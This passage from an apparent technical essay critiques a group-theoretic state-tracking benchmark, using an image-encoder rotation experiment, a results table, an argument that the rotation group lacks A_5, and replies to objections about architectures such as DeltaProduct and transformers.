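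Their experiment used seven scanned 3D objects and three sets of six moves. The first set shifts the object across the picture, which gives an abelian group. The second combines shifts with rotations in the plane of the picture, which gives a solvable group. The third turns the object by 30 degrees in either direction about each of three axes. With the encoder fixed, they trained a linear map for each move to predict the embedding after the move from the embedding before it. They then chained up to 20 of these maps and compared the result with the embedding of the true final picture. In the table, a score of 0 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 1 means a prediction no better than always predicting the average embedding.

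| Encoder | Shifts, 5 moves | Shifts, 20 moves | Plane motions, 5 moves | Plane motions, 20 moves | 3D rotations, 5 moves | 3D rotations, 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2-Base (transformer) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Larger encoders did little better. For 20 rotations, DINOv2's error fell only from 0.75 to 0.71 when the model grew from 86 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

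The errors are real, but the word problem explains them poorly. The encoder receives only one picture of the final pose, rendered after the rotations were multiplied. A table with 60 entries could assign embeddings with exactly the required property to one object in the 60 poses that correspond to A_5, and a shallow circuit can store such a table. The experiment's long products come from chaining the linear maps, which happens outside the encoder.

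Even a single transformation of an image can be hard to capture with a linear map on its embedding. For DINOv2, a linear map explained 79% of the variance in the embedding after a 10-pixel shift, 45% after a 30-degree rotation in the plane of the picture, and 32% after a 30-degree rotation that brought hidden sides into view. The change in what is visible is a likelier cause of the poor fit in the last case than non-commutativity, because rotations about one axis form an abelian group.

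The group generated by the moves in the experiment also contains no copy of A_5, although Lyu and colleagues state that it does. The matrix of a 30-degree turn has only the entries 0, 1, ±1/2 and ±√3/2, so every product of such matrices has entries of the form a + b√3 with a and b rational. A_5 contains elements of order 5, and the diagonal entries of a rotation of order 5 add up to (1 + √5)/2 or (1 − √5)/2, neither of which has that form. The group is infinite and non-solvable, so a sequence task built on it could still be hard, but the task would have to give the network the rotations instead of the finished picture.

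### Objections to the benchmark, and replies

A word problem in A_5 has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, an exact label at every step and nothing irrelevant in the input. In ordinary text, a reader has to find the few sentences that change the situation and ignore the rest. Errors in reading and retrieval may matter much more there than errors in composing, as they did for IDS4 in the shell game. The benchmark's simplicity arguably makes failures informative, because a network that cannot compose with every label supplied and no distractions will not do better on longer, messier input. This argument supports using the test to find weaknesses, but it gives no reason to expect that a network that passes will cope with real text.

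Researchers can also design a network to pass the benchmark. A reflection can swap two numbers exactly, so a model built from reflections starts with an operation that suits S_5. Siems and colleagues can reply that DeltaProduct still has to learn which reflections to use, and that they derived its update by taking several steps of gradient descent per token on a memory task. That makes the design less artificial, but an improvement on S_5 is still a weak reason to prefer an architecture for language when the ability to solve it can be removed with almost no increase in loss.

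The hardest objection to answer is that transformers became the standard architecture for language even though they fail this test on long words in a single pass. They can write out the steps when needed, and the strongest models then follow very long lists of swaps. One reply is that writing out the steps takes time and tokens, which matters when a system has to answer at once. Another is that a missing ability may appear as a need for more training data rather than as visible mistakes, as the theory of Merrill, Li and colleagues predicts. Their comparison of hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues counts against this, but it measured average loss over sources such as web pages, books and scientific papers, where few tokens are likely to depend on a long chain of updates. Records of program execution, where many tokens do, would be a stricter test.
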